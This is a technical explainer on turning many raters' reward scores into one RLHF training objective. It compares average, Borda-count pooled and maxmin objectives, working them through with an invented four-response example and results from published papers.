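# Optimizing a policy against a distribution of rater rewards

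## From many raters' rewards to one training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments as scores, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Usually each answer gets one score. But people disagree about what a good answer is, and researchers have built reward models that predict many scores for the same answer, either one per group of raters or a whole distribution. Whoever trains the language model must then choose which score to maximize, a choice that using a single score hides. They can maximize the average score, the lowest group's score, a cautious value between the two, or the score of one chosen kind of person, and these options lead to different assistants.

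### The standard pipeline

A pretrained model predicts text but does little else reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the three stages that usually follow pretraining. First, the model imitates answers that people wrote. Then people compare pairs of the model's answers, which is much easier than writing ideal ones. Writing ideal answers is slow and expensive, and for things like tone or politeness there is no single correct answer. In one example, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the position may have changed since its last update. The user prefers the second. The dataset keeps the prompt, the two responses and the winner, but not how much better the winner was.

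To get from wins to scores, most trainers assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers y to another response y′ depends only on the difference:

P(y beats y′) = σ(η · [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The steepness η determines how strongly a difference in reward affects choices. With η = 1, an option with a one-point lead in reward wins about 73% of comparisons, and one with a three-point lead wins about 95%. With η = 3, a one-point lead wins about 95%. Many papers leave η out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

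The reward model is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training (with η = 1) minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the recorded pairs, where the rater preferred y_w to y_l. This formula depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the data cannot determine the zero point of the scale. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training should end with. This is harmless with one reward, but it will cause problems with several raters, each with an unknown zero point.

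In the last stage the language model becomes a policy, a rule π(y|x) that gives each possible response a probability. Trainers adjust it to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The reference policy π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β is the price of moving. In practice the penalty amounts to subtracting β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each sampled response. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it has seen, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

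This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward r divided by β, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. A one-point lead in reward therefore multiplies a response's odds against its rival by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. This means that a modest disagreement about how to compute r can lead to very large differences in what the assistant says. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about errors in combining raters' judgments.

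The rescaling factor is infeasible to compute for real text because it sums over every possible response. Trainers instead approximate the solution by sampling responses and adjusting the policy's probabilities, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The other common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Rearranging the solution gives the reward as β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so a DPO policy still implies a single reward for each response.

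### Where the raters go missing

As *PEBS* (2026) points out, the standard training objective drops the label that identifies the rater, and the result fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual one. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if group i supplies a share w_i of the comparisons and prefers y to y′ with probability p_i, a single reward model trains toward the pooled probability Σ w_i p_i. This averages the groups' choices rather than their rewards, and the resulting ranking follows a voting rule called the Borda count.

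Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing label "hidden context" and give an example of the harm it can cause. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Perhaps 80% of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who needed that information to see how they could afford college are much worse off.

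A single training objective can lose a lot of disagreement about some qualities but little about others, at least among the raters in two datasets that Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Each dataset has several people judging the same material. In HelpSteer2, where raters score responses from 0 to 4, helpfulness scores for the same response differed by at least two points in 43% of cases, and 24% of responses received both low and high scores. In MultiPref, where raters compare pairs of responses, raters preferred opposite responses overall in 46% of pairs. For harmlessness, raters agreed fully on 87% of examples. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from carelessness or confusion about the instructions rather than a difference in values.

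### Reward models that keep more than one score

An invented example with one prompt and two groups of raters illustrates the alternatives. Group A is 80% of the population and group B is 20%. The four possible responses, with group A's reward first, are P = (8, 1), Q = (5, 6), R = (4, 4) and S = (2, 9). Group A likes P best, group B likes S best, and both think Q is decent.

One kind of reward model outputs these pairs, with a separate reward for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues learn the groups from the data with expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which raters belong together and refitting a reward model for each group. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, start instead from known groups, which are countries in a global opinion survey and demographic groups in an American one. Each group runs its own preference predictor on its private data and sends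 back only its reward, so the trainer receives a list of rewards for every response.

Another kind of model predicts a distribution of scores for each response without identifying which raters would give which scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues build two versions, both of which learn from ordinary comparisons. Their mean-and-variance model outputs a normal distribution. Their categorical model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced score levels, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise puts probabilities on ordered score levels. The choice between a normal and a categorical distribution matters for a response like P, whose scores have a mean of 6.6 and a standard deviation of 2.8. A normal distribution with those numbers peaks at 6.6, a score that no rater in the example would give, whereas a categorical model can put 80% of its probability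 on 8 and 20% on 1. Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a shape for the distribution. Their model generates reward samples by gradually removing noise from random numbers, the technique behind image generators, and a few dozen samples show the distribution's peaks.

A distribution can show that a fifth of raters hate P and that a fifth love S, but even a perfect one can't show that these are the same people.

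The remaining approach makes the rater an input, so the model takes a prompt, a response and a rater profile and predicts the score that a person with that profile would give. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares several systems that build the profile from a user's past choices. PAL, PReF and LoRe fit a short vector of numbers for each user, and VPL produces one by running the choices through an encoder. GPO takes the choices as worked examples when it makes a prediction, and SynthesizeMe turns them into a written persona for a judge model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which user A prefers a formal answer and user B a casual one. A shared reward model scores the two answers about the same and satisfies neither user, while a model that takes the user as an input can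 satisfy both.

*PerSPL* (2026) notes that a personalized model, unlike a pooled model, has to learn about each user from that user's few comparisons. Most of these systems try to reduce this data shortage by sharing structure across users. A model with profiles is still the most flexible option, because running it over a representative sample of profiles and collecting the scores yields a reward distribution, and running it over group labels yields group rewards.

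### Why training still needs one number

Whatever the reward model outputs, a training step scores the policy's response and raises or lowers its probability according to how that score compares with others. If P scores (8, 1) and Q scores (5, 6), the algorithm can't determine which to raise until someone specifies how to trade group A's three points against group B's five. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's a matter of timescale* that, when learning with several rewards, a list of values can't rank two policies if one entry goes up and another goes down, so the designer has to supply a function that turns the list into a number. Using a profile does produce a single score, but someone still has to choose whose profile to use.

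The collapse happens even in work meant to represent disagreement. To get a score for RLHF, Wang and colleagues average over their samples and over 19 attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. The resulting policy scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a standard test of chat quality, against 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained with two conventional reward models. This modest improvement must have come from a better mean, since the policy was trained only on the mean.

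Better statistics would not settle the choice of number either. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) analyzes training for several parties under three criteria: the average of their welfare, the welfare of the worst-off party, and the product of their welfares. The error from limited data shrinks at the same rate under all three, so none is easier to learn in that respect. They differ as social criteria. Liu and colleagues, approaching the problem from statistics, similarly treat deciding what to estimate as the central challenge, ahead of fitting a richer model.

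For the four responses, the most obvious candidates look like this. The mean and the standard deviation weight the groups 80 to 20.

| Response | Group A (80%) | Group B (20%) | Mean | Minimum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Q | 5 | 6 | 5.2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 0 |
| S | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 2 | 2.8 |

With the same raters and the same opinions, ranking by the mean puts P first, while ranking by the minimum puts Q first and P last. If the reference policy gives the four responses equal probability and β = 1, the closed-form solution with the mean as reward produces P 73% of the time and Q 18%. With the minimum as reward, it produces Q 70% of the time, R 26%, and P about 1%.

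The spread is informative only alongside the mean. R has no spread, but both groups like it less than Q. P and S have the same spread, although one suits the majority and the other the minority.

(The example takes for granted that an 8 from group A means as much as an 8 from group B, and that the spread reflects real disagreement and not the reward model's own mistakes. Neither is safe to assume of an actual reward model.)

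*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses a family of rules that covers the continuous range between the mean and the minimum. In the notation of risk, the half of the family that covers this range is the entropic value, −(1/θ) · log Σ w_i exp(−θ r_i), where θ is the degree of risk aversion. The formula gives the mean when θ is near zero and approaches the minimum as θ grows. A trainer can also penalize spread directly by maximizing the mean minus λ times the variance or the standard deviation. The adjustable parameters are then θ, λ, β for the KL penalty, and η for Bradley-Terry steepness. The letters vary from paper to paper. Liu and colleagues write τ for the KL weight and use β for how reliably a rater's choices follow the reward. In Halpern and colleagues, the KL weight is 1/β, so a large β means a weak penalty.

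### Each response, or everything the policy produces

"Maximize the minimum" is still ambiguous. A trainer can take the minimum for each response and then average over responses,

E_y [ min_i r_i(x, y) ],

or average each group's reward over everything the policy produces and only then take the minimum,

min_i E_y [ r_i(x, y) ].

A policy that answers with P half the time and S half the time always gives a response that one group rates poorly. The lower reward is 1 for P and 2 for S, so the response-level value is 1.5. But group A's average reward is (8 + 2)/2 = 5 and group B's is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the policy-level value is 5. This equals the policy-level value of always answering with Q, which scores 5 by both calculations.

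The best policies also differ. Ignoring the KL penalty, always giving Q is optimal at the response level. At the policy level, it is better to give Q seven times in eight and P one time in eight, so that both groups average 5.375. This raises group A's average and lowers group B's, which was higher under Q alone. But a member of group B who gets P receives a response worth 1.

The ambiguity disappears with the mean, because averaging over groups and then over responses gives the same result as the reverse. Mertens and colleagues state the general rule for multi-objective learning, which is that the order can change the best policy only if the combining function is nonlinear. In their examples, a company that processes videos all day cares about its average speed and power use, so it should average first. A patient who will undergo a treatment once has no use for the average outcome and should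 judge each possible outcome as a whole before averaging. The two orders can give very different results. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy has one and a half times the expected return of another on both objectives, but scores zero in every episode when the objectives are combined within the episode.

An assistant seems to fit both cases. Someone who uses it daily may well care about the average, while someone who asks one question about a medical symptom is closer to the patient. The policy-level average usually also runs over prompts, so good results for a group on one subject could offset bad results on another, which a response-level minimum would not allow. Mertens and colleagues argue that harms on different timescales can occur in the same problem and that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time. Their example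 is workers' exposure to toxic substances over a day, a month and longer periods.

Both policy-level and response-level objectives are in use. Chakraborty and colleagues use a policy-level objective, maximizing the smallest of the groups' expected rewards minus the KL penalty. Srewa and colleagues use a response-level objective, combining each response's group rewards into a single reward for PPO. Their method also reweights the groups at every step according to a running average of past rewards, so it shares something with the policy-level form.

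The response-level form is easier to work with because any fixed rule for combining the rewards gives each response a fixed score, and the closed-form solution holds with that score in place of r(x, y). At the policy level, the worst-off group depends on the current policy, so the weight on each group's reward can shift during training. The policy-level form also requires information about which rewards come from the same people. Separate group rewards and rater profiles include this information, but a distribution for each response does not. For example, group B's average over P and S cannot be computed without knowing that the 1 and the 9 came from the same group.

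## Maximizing the average reward across raters

The expected-reward objective replaces a response's rater rewards with their weighted average, r̄(x, y) = Σ w_i r_i(x, y), and trains the policy on that number as if one person had given it. The closed-form solution becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̄(x, y)/β).

This formula uses only the average of the raters' scores. Response P scores 8 with group A and 1 with group B, which averages to 6.6 when the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population. A response that both groups scored at 6.6 would have the same average. If the reference policy makes the two responses equally likely, the trained policy will too, whatever the value of β. Estimating the spread of scores more accurately would not change this.

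### Arguments for the average

The best-known argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 derived a sum of utilities from premises that do not mention adding anything up. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A policy is a lottery over responses, so the setting carries over. The premises are:

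1. The overall ranking of lotteries from better to worse obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys them too.
3. A lottery that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the ex ante Pareto principle.)

It follows that the overall ranking must match the expected value of a sum of individual utilities, each on a suitably chosen scale. Multiplying someone's utilities by a positive number leaves their choices unchanged but changes their weight in the sum, so the theorem allows some people to count for more than others. Harsanyi got equal weights from a separate argument about an impartial observer who has the same chance of being anyone. In the running example, this observer has an 80% chance of being in group A, and expects 6.6 from P and 5.2 from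 Q. The philosopher John Rawls later argued that someone in this position would instead choose the option whose worst outcome is best, which is Q.

Harsanyi's premises exclude both ways of maximizing the minimum. Flipping a coin between P and S gives each group 5 on average, while R gives each group 4. The response-level minimum is 1.5 for the coin flip and 4 for R, so it ranks R higher even though R is worse for every group, which violates the Pareto principle. The policy-level minimum avoids this violation, but it is 1 for P, 2 for S and 5 for the coin flip, which violates expected utility theory because a mixture can't be better than both of the options it mixes.

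Defenders of the minimum can reject the premises. Greaves notes that critics have questioned whether an overall ranking has to obey expected utility theory, and someone who thinks both groups deserve a chance at their favorite might well prefer the coin flip to either P or S. People who value equality for its own sake also have reason to reject the Pareto principle in this form. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up utilities inferred from choices under risk, which may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" never had a precise scale of its own, which makes this mostly a dispute about words. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *The Oxford Handbook of Well-Being and Public Policy*, emphasize that the result does not extend well to Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, which economists treat as standard. Reward model scores come from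 comparisons between two definite responses, not from choices between lotteries, so nothing guarantees that they are the utilities in the theorem.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive the average differently. They consider a single policy that has to serve several types of user because it can't tell which type is asking. Comparisons determine each type's reward differences but not its zero point, so they require a combining rule to rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) meets this requirement. For example, adding 10 to all of group B's scores changes none of its predicted choices. Every average rises by 2, so P stays first. But group A's score is now always the lower one, so the ranking by minimum changes from Q first to P first.

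Shirali and colleagues conclude that this rules out maxmin and the product of rewards. That seems slightly too strong. Unlike the average, those rules need an assumption to fix the zero points, but trainers who use them usually supply one by normalizing the rewards.

PPO can also maximize the average without modification, and the trainer doesn't have to compute every rater's reward. It can draw one rater at random in proportion to the weights and use that rater's score, which gives the same objective in expectation but with more noise. Errors about one small group have little effect on the average. If the reward model is off by 3 points on how a group with 1% of the weight would score a response, the average moves by 0.03, while the minimum could move by the full 3.

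### A single reward model does not average rewards

Ordinary RLHF trains on one score fitted to everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count rather than their average reward. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another response.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for an idealized case with unlimited comparisons and a freely adjustable score for each response. At the minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which works out to

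E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_z[P(y beats z)],

where z is a random competing response. The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side depends on y only through its score r(y), and it rises as r(y) rises. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. The identity goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO inherits the same ranking. Some developers replace the vote shares with the majority's choice before fitting, and Halpern and colleagues note that responses then rank by how many head-to-head majorities they win.

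The Borda count depends mostly on how often people prefer a response, not on how strongly they prefer it. It happens to agree with the average for the four responses in the running example. But if group B scored P −10 instead of 1, P's average would fall to 4.4, below Q's 5.2. P would still beat Q 76% of the time in the pooled data, because group B already chose Q over P in more than 99% of its comparisons.

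This is what goes wrong in the Pell Grant example. Telling students about the grant has the higher expected utility, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information lowers each high-income user's utility by 1 point and raises each low-income user's by 10, with the groups again at 80% and 20%. The average gain is −0.8 + 2.0 = 1.2, so maximizing expected reward favors including the information. But an answer that includes it wins only 42% of comparisons against one that doesn't, so the pooled reward model learns to score the answer without it higher.

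Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the distortion as a reweighting of raters. They assume that rewards are linear in a response's features and that the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit then points in the same direction as an average of the raters' rewards, with each rater weighted in proportion to how unpredictable their choices are. Raters with the strongest preferences count least because their choices are the most predictable, and their weight approaches zero as their preferences get stronger. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat this as purely a fault, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

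The two rankings coincide when disagreement acts like the same well-behaved random noise on every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward even when the majority sides with the better response in every pair.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the raters saw. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. In another example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The average reward ranks medium summaries last, but the pooled fit ranks them first.

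Shirali and colleagues tested how often the choice of alternatives matters with real opinions by estimating group rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, about 20%, and the top answer for 136. In half of the affected questions, a modest departure from uniform sampling was enough. The ranking was stable for most questions, but survey questions with a few fixed answers are much simpler than free text.

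### Recovering the average from pooled comparisons

Since anonymous comparisons alone cannot in general identify the average reward, any method for recovering it needs an extra assumption or extra data.

Aouad and colleagues add the assumption that individual rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. If two responses have average rewards that differ by t, a random rater prefers the first with probability g(t) = E[σ(t + ε)], where ε is that rater's deviation from the average difference. This probability rises with t, and symmetry makes g(0) exactly one half, so the response with the higher average always wins a majority. Their sign estimator trains the reward model to predict which response the majority prefers, without having to match the size of the majority. It replaces the usual logistic loss with a count of wrongly ranked comparisons. Because this count has no useful gradient,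 they use a smooth approximation and sharpen it during training. With linear rewards, the error in the estimated direction shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

A test of the sign estimator used 200 "digital twins", personas that a language model plays using a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The personas judged 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. With 200,000 training comparisons, the standard pooled fit pointed 63° away from the true average direction and disagreed with the average preference on about 13% of pairs. The sign estimator reduced these errors to 41° and under 8%. It also beat an expectation-maximization method that sorted raters into two, three or five groups, even though that method was given which comparisons came from the same rater. An error of 41° is still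 large, the raters were simulated, and two random personas differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical pair. But nothing in the data enforced the symmetry that the theory requires, so the estimator seems to tolerate some departure from it.

The sign estimator does not handle the Pell Grant case well, because the disagreement is very asymmetric. Many people have a mild dislike, while a few get a large benefit. With the invented numbers above, the estimator would follow the 58% preference and drop the grant.

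Extra data can replace the symmetry assumption. Shirali and colleagues show that even two labels from the same person help, because the correlation between one rater's answers indicates how much raters differ. They use this correlation to estimate the variance of the reward difference, then add a correction for that variance to DPO. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO produced a compromise between them, while the corrected version moved toward the responses with the highest average reward.

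If every type labels every pair, the average reward can be learned exactly by training only on pairs where all types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all types prefer y to y′, as opposed to all preferring y′, are the product of the individual odds. Each type's odds are the exponential of its reward difference, so the product is the exponential of the summed differences. Shirali and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, and three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the DPO policy's from 67.4% to 71.7%. The drawback is that the method discards every pair on which the types disagree. They prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this kind that learns the right policy must discard them. In practice, they recommend training a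 reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and relabeling the data with the result.

Asking the same person the same question repeatedly also works. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that the number of repeats needed per user and task to rank models by average utility grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two models. No method can do better, and a naive approach needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. But even a few repeats may be hard to get. The model-comparison site LM Arena had collected 240,000 votes by January 2024, fewer than three per user.

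Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, instead propose recording how long each choice takes. In a standard psychological model of decisions, people choose faster when their preference is stronger, so response time indicates how strong the preference is, which the choice alone doesn't. With response times, one anonymous choice per person is enough to recover the average preference, provided that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. Standard preference datasets for language models don't include response times, so the researchers tested the method on synthetic data and data from an existing experiment on choices over time.

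### Weighted sums and mixed policies

In multi-objective RLHF, the designer combines separate reward models by giving each reward r_k a weight λ_k, with the weights summing to one, and running reinforcement learning on Σ λ_k r_k. Each reward may represent a group of raters or a quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Every new set of weights requires another training run.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid the repeated runs by training one policy π_k for each reward and combining the finished policies:

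π(y|x) ∝ Π_k π_k(y|x)^λ_k.

This follows from the closed-form solution, in which each π_k is proportional to π_ref · exp(r_k/β). Raising these policies to the powers λ_k and multiplying them gives π_ref · exp(Σ λ_k r_k/β), the policy that training on the weighted sum of rewards would have produced. The result is exact only if every policy started from the same reference model, used the same β and reached its optimum. It also applies to the probabilities of whole responses, so multiplying the policies' next-word probabilities during generation only approximates it. Combining the policies this way also requires keeping all the models in memory.

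Multiplying policies gives very different results from picking one at random for each user. In the running example with β = 1, using group A's ideal policy 80% of the time and group B's the other 20% would produce S, group B's favorite, in 19% of answers and the compromise Q in 5%. The multiplied policy produces S in 3% and Q in 18%, because multiplication favors responses that aren't unlikely under either policy.

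Wang, Gui and colleagues mostly tested a version that chooses the weights to help the worst-served objective, so their results are limited evidence about maximizing the average reward. They trained Qwen 2.5-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare its answers with the reference model's. With a strong KL penalty (β = 0.5), the mixed policy's win rates averaged 55%, against about 52% for Reward Soups, which combines the separately trained models with equal weights. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the mixed policy averaged 51% and Reward Soups 53.5%.

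### What is left for the minority

The main objection to maximizing the average is that it can leave a minority with almost nothing. When β = 0.1, P's lead of 1.4 points over Q in average reward multiplies its odds against Q by about 1.2 million, so the policy almost always answers with P. Group B then gets a reward of 1, although Q would give it 6 and still give group A 5.

A utilitarian would reply that the average already counts group B's loss in full. Moving from Q to P lowers the reward of each member of group B by 5 points and raises the reward of each member of group A by 3. Group A is four times as large, so the weighted gain is 2.4 and the weighted loss is 1.0. If each member of group B lost more than 12 points, Q would have the higher average. In the Pell Grant example, maximizing the average protects the minority, while optimizing against the pooled reward model does not.

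The reply is good if the scores show the full size of the loss, but there are reasons to doubt that they will. Raters who score responses from 0 to 10 can't report a 12-point loss, so no scores from group B could make Q beat P on that scale. Comparisons have no such ceiling in principle, but they become uninformative when preferences are strong. A rater who prefers Q by 5 points picks P about once in 150 comparisons, and one who prefers it by 16 points picks P about once in nine million, a difference that no realistic dataset could detect.

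Shirali and colleagues favor equal weights as the natural default but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Raising group B's weight from 20% to just over 37.5% puts Q ahead of P. The objective is still a weighted sum, so training stays simple, and adding a constant to a rater's rewards still doesn't change which policy is best. But the extra weight applies to every prompt, including those where group B is already the better-served group.

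## Maximizing the reward of the worst-off group

A trainer who gives group B extra weight has to decide beforehand how much extra. The maxmin objective lets the results decide, because it maximizes the average reward of whichever group fares worst:

max_π { min_i E[r_i(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from the egalitarian tradition in social choice theory, which judges a society by the welfare of its worst-off member. On this view, gains for better-off people cannot make up for a loss to the worst-off. The population weights w_i don't appear in the formula, so a group with 1% of the users counts as much as one with 80%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists maxmin among the methods that make the rule for combining preferences more explicit than pooled training does, but notes that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

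### MaxMin-RLHF step by step

The method of Chakraborty and colleagues needs to know which comparisons came from the same rater, but not which group the rater belongs to. The trainer picks the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and alternates between two steps:

1. For each rater, calculate how probable each reward model makes all of that rater's choices, and assign the rater to the model with the highest probability.
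2. Refit each reward model, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, on the comparisons from its assigned raters.

This is expectation-maximization with hard assignments, so every rater belongs wholly to one group. Suppose a rater in the running example prefers S to P and Q to P. Group A's rewards give those two choices a joint probability of about 0.0001, and group B's give them 0.993, so two comparisons are enough to place the rater in group B. Real preferences are rarely this far apart. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work arguing that two-way comparisons alone can fail to separate subpopulations, and that raters may need to give richer feedback, such as three-way comparisons. Choosing the number of groups also involves a tradeoff. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* explains that separate models reduce the bias from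 lumping different people together but leave each model with less data.

Once the reward models exist, each policy training step estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the lowest, and makes a PPO update on that group's reward minus the KL penalty. If the four responses are equally likely at first, group A averages 4.75 and group B averages 5, so the first update uses group A's reward. That update makes P more likely, which lowers group B's average, and the updates soon switch to group B's reward.

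### A lower bound on what pooled training costs

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about ordinary RLHF. Let F_u(π) be group u's average reward under a policy π minus the KL penalty, and let π_u be the policy that maximizes it. If π is the policy trained on the pooled reward model, group u's alignment gap is F_u(π_u) − F_u(π). They prove that for a sufficiently distinct group, this gap cannot fall below some positive value, however much data the trainer collects.

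The argument assumes that rewards are linear in some features of the response. It measures how different two groups are by the total variation distance between their preference probabilities. With two groups, call this distance ε. (With more, ε is how much farther group u lies from some other group j than any remaining group does.) Pooled preference probabilities are a weighted mixture of the groups' own, so with two groups they lie a fraction 1 − w_u of the way from group u's to the other group's. Bradley-Terry probabilities can't move that far unless the reward parameters move too, and the parameters must therefore differ by at least ε(1 − w_u)/(4D), where D is the largest feature length. This leads to

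gap_u ≥ λ_ψ · ε² · (1 − w_u)² / (64 · β² · L_π · D²),

where λ_ψ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix and L_π is one divided by the smallest probability that the policies give any response. The published theorem leaves out the two squares, although its proof squares the bound on the parameters. The version with squares is weaker, since both factors are at most one.

The bound's numerical value is nearly useless for a language model because some possible responses have extremely small probabilities, which makes L_π enormous and the floor close to zero. The theorem still shows that the floor rises as a group becomes more distinct or smaller. Size matters less than the emphasis on minorities suggests, since shrinking a group from half the population to almost nothing only quadruples the floor.

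When groups want different things, any single policy gives at least one group less than its ideal policy would, so this result isn't specific to single-reward RLHF, although Chakraborty and colleagues call it an impossibility result for that method. In the running example, without a KL penalty, group A's ideal policy would give it 8 and group B's would give it 9. The maxmin policy gives each group 5.375. The theorem is a good reason not to expect one policy to suit everyone, but it isn't a reason to maximize the minimum instead of a properly computed average.

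### The weights behind a maxmin policy

A maxmin policy turns out to be an average-reward policy with unusual weights. The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average, because that average puts all its weight on the smallest number. The objective can therefore be written as

max_π min_λ { Σ λ_i E[r_i(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) },

where the weights λ_i are nonnegative and add up to one. It helps to imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the weights that make it look worst.

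Wang, Gui and colleagues then apply Sion's minimax theorem. The expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so the adversary can move first without changing the value. Once the weights are fixed, the trainer faces an ordinary average-reward problem with the familiar solution π_λ ∝ π_ref · exp(Σ λ_i r_i/β). Putting this back into the objective leaves a function of the weights alone:

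D(λ) = β · E_x log E_{y∼π_ref} [exp(Σ λ_i r_i(x, y)/β)].

The adversary minimizes D, which is convex. The slope of D with respect to λ_i is group i's average reward under π_λ, so the adversary reduces D by moving weight from groups with higher average reward to groups with lower average reward. At the minimum, all groups with positive weight have the same average reward, and no group has a lower one. The same weights apply to every prompt, so maxmin, like a fixed extra weight, can favor group B even on prompts where group B is already doing better.

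In the running example without a KL penalty, D(λ) is just the highest weighted score among the four responses. If group A's weight is λ, those scores are:

- P: 8λ + 1(1 − λ) = 1 + 7λ
- Q: 5λ + 6(1 − λ) = 6 − λ
- R: 4
- S: 2λ + 9(1 − λ) = 9 − 7λ

S has the highest score when λ is below 1/2, Q from 1/2 to 5/8, and P above 5/8. The highest score is smallest at λ = 5/8, where P and Q tie at 5.375. So the adversary puts 5/8 of the weight on group A and 3/8 on group B, although group A is 80% of the population.

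Because of the tie, the weights alone don't determine how often to use P and how often Q. If the policy uses P with probability p and Q otherwise, group A averages 5 + 3p and group B averages 6 − 5p. Both averages equal 5.375 at p = 1/8, the mixture given earlier. A KL penalty removes the tie. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, group A's weight is about 0.59 and both groups average 5.07. The policy then produces P 29% of the time, Q 39%, R 9% and S 23%.

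Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) derive the same kind of formula for D while studying safety constraints in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. In an appendix, they apply it to maxmin and assert that the optimal weighting always puts all the weight on the group with the smallest value of E_x log E_{y∼π_ref} [exp(r_i/β)].

The example contradicts this. As β approaches zero, that formula compares each group's best available score, 8 for group A and 9 for group B, and selects group A. Training on group A's reward alone produces P every time and gives group B a reward of 1, the lowest worst-group reward among the four responses. With β = 1, the formula also selects group A, and group B averages 1.3 instead of the 5.07 it could have had. The mistake may come from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the adversary loses nothing by choosing a single group.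 But all the weight stays on one group only if that group is still the worst off under a policy trained entirely for it. The main results of Huang and colleagues don't depend on the appendix.

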